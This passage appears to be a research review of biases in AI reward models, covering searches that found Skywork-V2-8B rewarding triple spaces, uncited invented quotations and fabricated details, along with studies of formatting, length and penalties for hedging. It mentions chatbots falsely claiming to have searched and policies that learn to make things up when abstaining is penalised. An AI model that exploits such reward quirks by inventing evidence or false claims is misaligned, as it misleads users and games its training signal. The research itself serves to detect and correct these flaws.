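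The deep search did best, followed by the intermediate and then the flat one. This trend was roughly the same across the six topics that produced any results. But the researchers ran each version only once because of cost, and they say firm conclusions would need more runs. The score also compares descriptions of preferences rather than their effects, so it can count one preference twice if a language model describes it in two very different ways.

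Another reason to expect depth to help is that the first step mostly proposes features that some sampled response already contains. For example, no sampled response on politics had triple spaces, and the search reached them only after three rounds of variation, starting from a single response with a typo.

### Biases planted on purpose

A search that finds no biases may have missed some. To estimate how often the proposal step misses a bias, Wang and colleagues planted biases and checked whether the step identified them. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure" or "Certainly", using section headings, and using lists. The same reward model served as both the reward model and the judge. If a response had the planted attribute, they added a fixed bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. They also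 added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

Detection was best when some of the sampled responses had the attribute and some did not. This makes sense because the language model can only detect a contrast between responses it is shown. If half of the responses contain lists, half of all random pairs differ in whether they contain one. If only 1% or as many as 99% contain lists, about 2% of pairs differ. Nobody is likely to suspect rare attributes, so the proposal step is weakest where it would be most useful. The researchers suggest that repeated variation may make up for this.

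For the "Sure" openings, the language model still proposed relevant attributes when the noise was many times larger than the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the step does more than pick out what separates high scores from low ones. But the language model may propose such openings whatever the scores are, because they are a well-known habit of chatbots. A run without any planted bonus would show how often that happens. All three planted attributes are already well known, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the method can find unfamiliar ones. Each data point also comes from only ten trials, so a success rate of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

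The researchers conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive bias, but probably haven't found every bias either. For example, their search found a preference for triple spaces only on political prompts. When they later measured that preference on every topic, it was even stronger for conspiracy theories and for questions about the model's consciousness, where the searches had ended with other attributes. So although the searches found nothing for 13 topics, Skywork-V2-8B may still have biases there.

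The search misses some biases by design, because the researchers discourage proposals that would require major changes to a response. Such changes are hard to make without altering other features too. The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, and flattery may be one.

### A real effect with the wrong description

The description of a confirmed attribute may still be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model gives higher scores to responses with uncited quotations from officials, then showed that this was probably one case of a broader preference for invented detail. They therefore recommend reading the counterfactual pairs by hand.

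The list of ten may contain further overlaps. Chatbots often refuse or hedge on all five topics, and many of the published sample responses are one-sentence refusals. Several of the confirmed attributes add a sentence to such a refusal, for example a suggestion to see a mental health professional, a list of common mistakes, a checklist for reporting the behaviour, or a quotation. Skywork-V2-8B may have a separate preference for each of these, or it may mainly prefer responses that do more than refuse. A control with a harmless extra sentence would help here too.

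He and colleagues work on the descriptions directly. Their system, RewardExplainer, is a small language model trained to read two responses and explain why a particular reward model scored one higher. It first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs. Then it samples its own explanations for up to 4,000 further pairs, and each explanation is tested as described earlier, by adding the feature to one response and removing it from the other. Finally, the model is trained with direct preference optimisation to produce explanations more like those that passed than those that failed.

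The researchers tested the result on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. These are the shares that passed when the explainer was based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters:

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
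| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helps, but even the best figure is far from perfect, since about a quarter of the explanations would pass if every edit moved the reward up or down at random. The test also uses one pair at a time, and any change in the right direction counts, however small, whereas Wang and colleagues average over many prompts.

To find biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for which they had a human preference. They kept an explanation only if it passed the editing test and the reward model disagreed with the person about that pair. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six descriptions: padding, polished and prestigious wording, repeating the user's context, widening the scope of the answer, assertive phrasing, and precise statements of uncertainty. Their example of the last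 one is a question about how accurate a model will be after an update. The plain answer is "around 70%". The altered answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" in this estimate, a figure that nothing in the question supports.

This method uses human choices where Wang and colleagues use a judge, which removes one source of error but adds another. People compared whole responses, so if a reader rejected the longer response because it was wrong, an explanation about its polished wording could still pass both conditions, even if that reader liked polish. Fifty pairs is also a small sample. If a reward model agreed with people on three quarters of them, only 12 or 13 would be left to explain. Because the explainer works from two existing responses, it has no evidence about attributes that neither contains, such as triple spaces.

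He and colleagues summarised explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of RM-Mistral-7B, some of which conflict. One is a preference for plain answers with little extra commentary. Another is a preference for answers that go beyond the question with background and wider implications. Both may be true for different prompts, but the descriptions don't show which ones.

### Reading the data instead

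A third approach finds a pattern first and only then asks a language model for ideas. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply it to the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. They turn both responses in a pair into text embeddings and subtract one from the other, which gives 1,536 numbers describing how the responses differ. Then they train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs those numbers from a short list of features. They use 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for any one pair. Because so few can be active, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable kind of difference.

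A language model now reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. To check the description, a second language model reads 300 other pairs and says which response fits it better. The researchers keep a feature only if these answers correlate significantly with its actual values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. Last, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

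P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(constant + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

A positive β means that people tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, the win rate was 19 percentage points higher for responses with Markdown headings, lists and bold text, and 31 points lower for refusals. In HH-RLHF, an older collection of comparisons, the win rate was 14 points lower for responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. These features also predict people's choices fairly well. On average, their improvement over chance is 67% as large as that of a reward model trained on the same data, though only 30% as large on HH-RLHF.

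They also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles from individual pairs, much like the first step of Wang and colleagues' search. Across five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder's top 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the prompting method's top 50. The prompting method missed the preference for Markdown on LMArena, but it tended to find broader principles, and Movva and colleagues consider the two methods complementary.

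This approach has a serious gap when used to test whether reward models favour invented detail. The researchers acknowledge that text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data. The features also describe correlations with human choices, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn something else. If none of the pairs contain triple spaces, analysing them cannot show whether a reward model rewards triple spaces.

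Similar patterns show up in the data used to test reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding misleading shortcuts in text classifiers and applies it to RewardBench 2, the benchmark whose leaderboard Skywork-V2-8B topped. The method found both formatting and length without being set up to look for them. In the factuality section, Markdown headers were an important clue to which response was labelled better. In the safety section, the strongest clue was an apologetic refusal phrase, which made the odds of one label 161 times as high when it was present. A reward model could therefore gain points on the benchmark from surface clues, though this analysis did not test whether any model does.

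Researchers can also train autoencoders on a reward model's internal activity to study the model's own preferences rather than those of its labellers. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tried this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* and were doubtful about using it to discover unknown biases. Their version had not found all the features that affected the reward, and they weren't sure that it worked better than reading the outputs that a model scores highly. Wang and colleagues also had little success when they searched inside a reward model for undesirable features that raise its scores, though they think the approach deserves further study.

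## Do reward models prefer redundant spacing and other needless formatting?

Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces the most surprising result of their search. These are the full results for Skywork-V2-8B on new prompts that ask a chatbot for its opinion of political events or politicians:

| Rewriter | Bias strength | Predicted share of people choosing triple spaces | Judge win rate |
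|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +1.27 ± 0.30 | 78% | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.20 ± 0.29 | 77% | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.00 ± 0.52 | 73% | 0.02 |

The third column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each average difference in reward. For a typical pair, the rewards imply that about three in four people would pick the text with extra spacing, but the judge almost never picked it.

Two of the other 16 candidates in the final test were also mainly about layout. One was adding a "Notes:" subsection to the comments that document Python code, and the other was writing long bullets for TikTok ideas. Neither passed the stricter tests, so triple spacing is the only layout preference among the ten confirmed biases.

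### From typos to triple spaces

The line of attributes that began with a typo in one sampled response developed as follows:

| Round of variation | Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

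The first two attributes lowered the reward, so Skywork-V2-8B does not simply reward careless text. Both stayed in the search only because its filters are lenient. The third attribute raised the reward. Changing "extra" spaces to "triple" spaces lowered the bias strength but also cut the judge win rate from 0.22 to 0.03. A few stray spaces are easy to overlook, which may explain why the vaguer "extra" had the higher win rate.

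These figures are rough because each comes from a batch of only 16 or 32 prompts, the batch changed from round to round, and GPT-5 mini did all the rewriting. The drop from +0.91 to +0.41 is therefore weak evidence that wider gaps get less reward.

### A preference that depends on the topic

The near-zero average for triple spaces hides these 20 results, each from a sample of 240:

| Topic | Bias strength of triple spaces |
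|---|---|
| Wanting a conspiracy theory confirmed | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Odd requests that look suspicious but are harmless | +1.43 ± 0.31 |
| Opinions on politics | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Opinions on moral dilemmas | +1.30 ± 0.37 |
| TikTok ideas | +1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| Short creative writing | +0.82 ± 0.29 |
| Help with unethical behaviour | +0.59 ± 0.24 |
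| Made-up events | +0.53 ± 0.22 |
| Misconceptions that the user believes | +0.41 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| Support with relationship problems | +0.20 ± 0.45 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 ± 0.37 |
| Criticism of the user's own text | −0.97 ± 0.27 |
| Simple webpages | −1.21 ± 0.22 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Short explanations of scientific concepts | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
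| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The margin of error is entirely above zero on 11 topics, entirely below zero on 7, and includes zero on 2. If these are 95% margins, like the others in the study, all the positive results except the one for misconceptions would remain statistically significant after a correction for 20 tests.

The 13 averages above zero add up to 13.90, and the 7 below zero add up to −12.49. The mean over the 20 topics is therefore

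(13.90 − 12.49) / 20 = 1.41 / 20 ≈ 0.07

This mean depends heavily on which topics the researchers included. Leaving out only workplace emails would raise it to 0.27, and the median topic has a bias strength of 0.47. The mean also gives each topic equal weight, whereas real users may ask for far more emails than opinions on conspiracy theories. A reward model's average preference for triple spaces in actual use could therefore be positive or negative.

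Wang and colleagues observe that the preference for extra spaces usually appears when a conversational prompt calls for plain text. Some of the penalties make practical sense, because extra spaces can break a program, and a user would have to remove them from an email before sending it. But readers' needs wouldn't explain why triple spaces lower the score of a short plain-text explanation of a scientific concept by 2.34 points and raise the score of an answer about the model's consciousness by 2.31.

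Unusual spacing may make it harder for the reward model to detect the features it rewards or penalises. That would raise the reward of responses that normally score badly, such as stock refusals, and lower the reward of good ones. Two of the three published sample responses on politics are hedges of this kind. But chatbots also refuse many requests for help with unethical behaviour, and the effect there is only +0.59. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing each response's change in reward with its original reward.

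### Spacing in other reward models

Wang and colleagues tested only the Skywork-V2 family, and no one seems to have published a replication of the triple-space preference in any other reward model.

The nearest test is an earlier one, *reWordBench*, in which Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of small change to the test pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They tried the changes on ten leading reward models, including an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B. One change puts a space on each side of every punctuation mark. Others put the text in quotation marks, add typos, or append empty phrases such as "and true is true".

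Most of these tests make the same change to both responses in a pair, then check whether the reward model still ranks the better one first. They don't measure whether the change itself raises scores. A reward model that gave every response the same large bonus for extra spaces would pass, because the bonuses would cancel out. It would fail only if the spaces raised one response's score more than the other's.

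Wu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially in large and small models, and in both scalar models and LLM judges. The scalar model that was best of the seven before the changes was no longer best after 18 of the 28 changes. A standard reward model that they trained ranked 93.6% of ordinary chat pairs correctly before the changes and an average of 78.3% after them, across the different kinds of change. Even where the rankings stayed largely the same, the rewards often changed a great deal. These results make it plausible that spacing affects other reward models, but they don't show in which direction.

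Another test by Wu and colleagues gives clearer evidence that reward models prefer a particular format. In RewardBench's mathematics section, every correct solution uses a typesetting command to put the final answer in a box, and every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. They swapped the two formats without changing the reasoning. The rewards of correct solutions fell and those of wrong solutions rose, and accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%. The reward models had evidently been rewarding the box as well as the mathematics. Either format is fine for a reader, so the extra reward for the box is a mistake.

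### Bold text, lists and emoji

The bias strengths for lists given earlier come from a check in which Wang and colleagues tested seven common features on Skywork-V2-8B. These are the full results for the broad mixture of prompts and for how-to guides:

| Feature added | Broad mixture | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
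| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Affirmative tone | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

An affirmative tone means phrases such as "Sure!" or "Certainly!" On the broad mixture, bold is the only feature that raises the reward, and five of the other six clearly lower it, so the common complaint that reward models favor decoration is wrong for most of the decoration tested here. The check did not involve a judge, so these numbers measure preferences, which may not be biases. A penalty for emoji, for instance, may match what most users want.

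The picture was different two years earlier. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected chatbot responses that contained a feature, removed it, and counted how often a preference model chose the version that still had it. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted a tie as half. The table gives the win rates in percent for the version with the feature:

| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
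|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
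| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

With 200 pairs, a win rate within about 7 points of 50% could be due to chance. Six of the seven models clearly favoured bold. They agreed on little else, and their win rates for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, a language model trained to compare responses, favoured every feature. The scalar reward models (FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM) were more selective, and all three usually scored the response with exclamation marks lower.

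FsfairX is the best comparison for Skywork-V2-8B, because both are Bradley–Terry reward models built on versions of Llama 3. Like Skywork-V2-8B, it strongly favoured bold and disfavoured emoji and exclamation marks. However, FsfairX favoured links, while Skywork-V2-8B disfavoured them on the broad mixture.

The comparison can only be approximate, partly because win rates ignore the size of each change. The studies also made different kinds of changes. Zhang and colleagues removed features that a chatbot had chosen to include, while Wang and colleagues added features to responses whether or not they suited them. A list that a chatbot wrote for a recipe probably belongs there, but one that a rewriter added to a two-sentence opinion probably doesn't, so a good reward model would treat the two differently.

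Zhang and colleagues argue that an unbiased reward model should score close to 50%, since the two versions differ only in format. This standard is too strict if people find the format useful. In the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose responses with bold text and lists, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 also favored emoji and links.

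### When people like the structure too

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this objection by asking people about the same pairs. For 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, they compared answers in prose with answers arranged as lists. Four reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred the list about equally often, so the models' rate alone does not show a severe bias. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

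People also favoured structure in these reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two contained one. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train the preference for lists out of the reward models, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, as one would expect if most of the preference had been justified.

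Low disagreement doesn't mean that the reward models can tell when a list is unwelcome, though. Suppose that both they and the human majority pick the list in 89.5 of 100 pairs. Each side then declines it in 10.5 pairs. If they both decline it in x of the same pairs, the number of disagreements is

(10.5 − x) + (10.5 − x) = 21 − 2x

With 12.6 disagreements, x is 4.2, so the reward models would still choose the list in about 6 of the 10 or 11 pairs where the human majority did not prefer it. If the models' choices were unrelated to the human majority's, x would be about 1.1 and there would be 18.8 disagreements, so the models do better than chance, but not by much. This estimate uses averages over four models and is based on very few pairs, and some of the human majorities were narrow.

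The published figures are thus consistent with the view that reward models' preference for lists usually matches what people want, but that the models often prefer a list even in the minority of cases where it is needless.

### Length, from reward to penalty

Padding is the best-known form of needless material in a response. On general questions, the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose the longer version much more often than people did. The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues gave a different pattern. These are the percentages of cases in which each reward model ranked the correct solution above the wrong one:

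| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is padded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 |

The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, about as long as the concise correct ones. The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when padding made it much longer than the wrong one, so it was apparently choosing by length.

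The four newer models do the reverse. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. With the AllenAI model, padding a correct solution makes it lose to a concise wrong one in 25 more of every 100 questions. It would be reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct solutions, but not to choose a wrong solution over a correct one because it is shorter. Some of these extra losses might be deserved, because the small language model that wrote the padding could have introduced errors.

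A concise answer also scored highest in an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). When a reward model built on Qwen3-32B scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy, it preferred "Rome" to "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". This is only one prompt, and the user had asked for a single fact.

The rewards of all five models in Fein and colleagues' study still rise with length on RewardBench 2. The correlation is 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. This is again the naive comparison, and it also mixes questions that call for long answers with questions that call for short ones. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and compared only responses to the same prompt, the correlations averaged about 0.10 in absolute value on general requests and 0.08 on mathematics. A reward model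 can therefore give long responses higher rewards overall and still penalise padding.

At least one recent reward model still prefers padded text. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a system that suggests further edits to an image, with a reward model based on users' clicks. The researchers wrote ten pairs of suggestions in which one version had extra modifiers that did not change the edit. The reward model scored the padded version higher in all ten. A model with no preference would do this about once in 1,000 tries.

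General-purpose reward models vary as well. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, divided RewardBench pairs according to whether the better response had more or less of a feature than the worse one. These are the accuracies in percent for three reward models:

| Better response has | FsfairX | GRM-gemma2-2B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
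|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | 95.1 | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| Fewer characters | 77.9 | 89.3 | 95.7 |
| More paragraph breaks | 93.2 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Fewer paragraph breaks | 75.6 | 90.7 | 93.9 |
| More exclamation marks | 90.8 | 94.3 | 97.9 |
| Fewer exclamation marks | 71.1 | 85.6 | 90.7 |

FsfairX loses about 17 points when the better response is the shorter one. The other two models lose about one point or less, and one of them has only 2 billion parameters, so small reward models don't always have a strong preference for longer responses.

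The rows on exclamation marks need more caution. They suggest that FsfairX prefers responses with exclamation marks, but when Zhang and colleagues removed the marks from responses and changed nothing else, it usually scored the version without them higher. The pairs that Shinoda and colleagues sorted differ in many ways, and responses with more exclamation marks may also be longer or chattier. Shinoda and colleagues also tested bold, but when the better response had less of it, every accuracy was either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that there were only a few such pairs.

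Overcorrection can be much more severe than in the models that Fein and colleagues tested. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tests a correction based on length alone, as a baseline for a more selective method. On RM-Bench, where the correct response is sometimes the plainer of the two and sometimes the more elaborate, the correction raised accuracy from 42.0% to 72.0% when the correct response was plainer, but lowered it from 87.6% to 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing, when it was more elaborate. On RewardBench 2, the same correction lowered the score by 9.4 points. These figures come from a single run, but a 41-point drop is unlikely to be noise.

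## Do reward models prefer fabricated detail?

Invented details can leave readers believing something false, while padding and triple spaces only waste their time. One of the 20 topics Wang and colleagues searched consists of questions about plausible events that never happened. In one question, a user asks whether an update to the video game *Elden Ring* secretly let PlayStation and PC owners play together. A chatbot that has no record of such a change should say so.

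On this topic, the search found a preference for brief quotations from a named official or agency, given as evidence without a citation. These are the results for Skywork-V2-8B on new prompts:

| Rewriter | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +1.29 ± 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.24 ± 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.10 ± 0.55 | 0.08 |

The three rewriters give nearly the same results, so the finding does not depend on how any one of them invents quotations. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that, with gaps of this size, 75% to 78% of people would choose the response with the quotation.

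### Made-up details about made-up events

A quotation is only one way to fake evidence, so Wang and colleagues checked for a broader preference. Before they saw the final test results, they wrote a new attribute by hand. To have this attribute, a response must include specific invented details about the fictitious event that are false but not obviously wrong. The rewriters had to preserve the approximate length, the style and tone, and whether the response refuses or complies. The researchers left out the instruction to keep the factual content, which they had used when testing bold text and lists, because here they wanted that content to change.

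The invented details had a bias strength of 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice that of the quotations. For a gap of 2.52, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 93% of people would choose the version with the invented details. The judge chose it 15.6% of the time (95% interval 13.2% to 18.4%).

The preference is less consistent than the 93% suggests. The width of the judge's interval implies about 750 pairs, which fits 256 responses edited by three rewriters. If the rewards come from the same pairs, a margin of ±0.51 means the individual reward differences had a standard deviation of about 7. If those differences were normally distributed, the invented details raised the reward in about 64% of pairs and lowered it in the rest. In a plain-language summary of the study, Wang and colleagues write only that the reward model "sometimes" preferred answers with problems such as made-up details.

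The fake search report is also a fabricated detail, though it failed the stricter tests. About 15% of the sampled responses claimed to have searched before any rewriting, so chatbots make this false claim unprompted. The judge's verdicts on it were mixed, perhaps because a response doesn't show whether a search took place.

### Refusals that say almost nothing

Wang and colleagues print three randomly chosen pairs for the quotation attribute. In all three, the original response is a one-line refusal:

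| Question about | Words in the original | What the rewriter did | Words after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper's correction | 12 | Added that the editor-in-chief said "That's false" | 20 |
| The *Elden Ring* update | 13 | Added that the developer stated "No crossplay changes" | 19 |
| A similar update to *Baldur's Gate 3* | 10 | Presented the refusal itself as a quotation from the developer | 14 |

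The first two originals give the user nothing, while the edited versions at least seem to answer the question. As with the additions to refusals, Skywork-V2-8B may therefore be rewarding substance over a nearly empty response. The third pair is more informative because the edit adds a source but no new information about the game. Its reward difference would help isolate the effect of the attribution, but Wang and colleagues don't report rewards for individual pairs.

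Three pairs are a small sample. If only 37% of the original responses were refusals, three random draws would all be refusals about 5% of the time, so the true share could be that low. But other evidence gives a reason to expect many refusals on this topic. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of how often language models make things up, compared questions about fictitious artworks and papers with questions about real but obscure ones. Models struggled with the obscure items but were more likely to abstain on the fictitious ones. The suggested explanation is that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, which may be enough to prompt a guess, while fictitious ones usually leave none.

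Unlike the quotation test, the test of invented details had a control for refusals. Its instructions should have stopped the rewriters from turning a refusal into an answer. But the rewriters also had to add specific details, which would still make a refusal more informative. Adding them would also make a 12-word refusal longer.

An edited refusal may also contradict itself. The *Elden Ring* response says that the chatbot can't verify the change and then quotes the developer discussing it. A judge could reject this response as incoherent without noticing that the quotation is invented, so the low judge win rates are ambiguous too. The published checks on the quality of the edits cover only the 17 candidates in the final test and don't show how well the rewriters followed the instructions for invented details.

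### Additions that cannot be false

Other results from the same study provide a rough comparison:

| Addition | Topic | Can it be false? | Bias strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | No | 2.46 to 3.20 |
| Invented details | Made-up events | Yes | 2.52 |
| Invented quotation | Made-up events | Yes | 1.10 to 1.29 |
| "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | No | 0.88 to 0.96 |
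| Triple spaces | Made-up events | No | 0.53 |

Two of the three printed pairs for the mental health advice also start from short refusals, such as "I can't help with that." The advice makes no factual claim about the conspiracy theory, yet it raised the reward about as much as invented details did on the other topic, so an addition to a refusal can evidently raise the reward a lot without being false. But triple spaces, which add no substance, raised the reward by only 0.53 on made-up events, so the reward model is not just reacting to any change in a stock refusal. The same change can have very different effects on different topics, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the 2.52 is due to invention.

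The objection about refusals applies less to the false claim to learn continuously, because that claim comes from questions about the model's consciousness, where the printed originals are full answers of 50 words or more. A chatbot of this kind doesn't change its parameters as it talks to people, and one of those originals correctly states that it can't learn from individual conversations. Adding the claim still raised the reward by less than one point, though the judge usually preferred the version without it. This is some evidence that Skywork-V2-8B rewards a false statement even when the original already answers the question. But the effect is small for this topic, where triple spaces raised the reward by 2.31, and the model may be rewarding the upbeat image of a chatbot that keeps improving.

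### How to separate invention from substance

The harmless extra sentence suggested earlier could serve as a control here. Researchers would write a third version of each response, with a true addition of the same length as the invented one. The measured effect then splits into two parts:

effect of saying more = reward with the true addition − reward of the original

effect of inventing = reward with the invented addition − reward with the true addition

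The bias strength is the effect of saying more plus the effect of inventing the detail. For the newspaper question, the true addition could be that many papers print their corrections in a fixed place. If saying more accounted for 2.4 of the 2.52 points, Skywork-V2-8B would score a true addition and an invented one almost equally. If it accounted for only 0.5, the invented one would score about 2 points higher.

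Nobody can add a true detail about an event that never happened, so the true addition would still have to be more general than the invented one, and the reward model might favour the invented one for being specific. Researchers could solve this by repeating the test on real but obscure events, where the true and false versions can differ in a single date or name. They should also report refusals and full answers separately. If the effect were large for refusals and close to zero for full answers, the main explanation would be that refusals contain so little content.

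Near-indifference would still be a problem if developers trained a policy on the rewards. *TruthRL* (2025), a paper on training language models to be truthful, varied only the reward for abstaining in one experiment. Penalising abstention increased hallucination, rewarding it led to excessive abstention, and a neutral reward worked best. A reward model that gives near-empty answers low scores also penalises abstention in effect, and a policy with no accurate information about an event can avoid the penalty by making something up.

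### A penalty for admitting doubt

An unsure chatbot can also answer and admit its doubt. Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models score such admissions, using about 27,000 questions with known answers. Their results don't depend on near-empty refusals or on a judge.

They compared a direct response, "The answer is" followed by an answer, with a hedged one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". With C for a direct correct answer, I for a direct wrong one and U for the expression of uncertainty, the ideal order given earlier is

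r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

The table averages results over four question sets. The first column is the sum of the second column and the published penalty, because its values are not published directly.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct wrong (%) | Hedged correct beats direct wrong (%) | Penalty (points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 40.1 | 9.4 | 33.6 |
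| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 58.7 | 28.1 | 30.6 | 5.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 76.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 | 12.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 72.8 | 45.7 | 27.1 | 5.4 |

Hedging a correct answer reduces how often the reward models rank it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-V2-8B ranks the correct answer higher in almost three quarters of cases, but less than half the time when that answer is hedged. DeBERTa has the smallest drop only because its accuracy was already near chance without hedging.

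All five models also prefer a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one on average. The only exception on any individual question set is the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

A reward model could reasonably penalise hedging only on questions it can answer. To test for this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the direct answers correctly, then compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Skywork-V2-8B preferred the direct version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% when it had not. The AllenAI model on PlausibleQA was again different, with corresponding rates of 84.6% and 23.5%, so a reward model can in principle penalise hedging selectively.

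Skywork-V2-8B carries some information about its own reliability. Fein and colleagues also appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. For Skywork-V2-8B, the preferred label correlated at 0.35 with whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. This was the highest of the five correlations, and the others ranged from 0.00 to 0.27. A complete lack of such information therefore can't explain the penalty for a hedging sentence.

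These tests used only one hedging phrase, and a reward model might treat a more informative one differently. In He and colleagues' example for RM-Mistral-7B, an unsupported "80–90% confidence" counted in a response's favour, which suggests that precise statements of doubt can earn a higher reward than plain answers. The reward models may also have learned what people choose, since Movva and colleagues found lower win rates for uncertain or evasive responses in an older collection of human comparisons. But people are unlikely to want a wrong answer to beat a correct one because the correct one was hedged.

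A general preference for responses that say more might explain why near-silent responses get lower reward, but it can't explain why hedged responses do, because a hedged response gives the same answer in more words. A preference for responses that sound informed could explain both results, but no one has tested this directly.

### Do citations raise the score?

If reward models score responses higher for looking well researched, they should favour responses with many citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where researchers choose between two answers to a scientific question. Language models wrote both answers from the same retrieved documents. The 102 researchers who made the choices could look up the cited sources.

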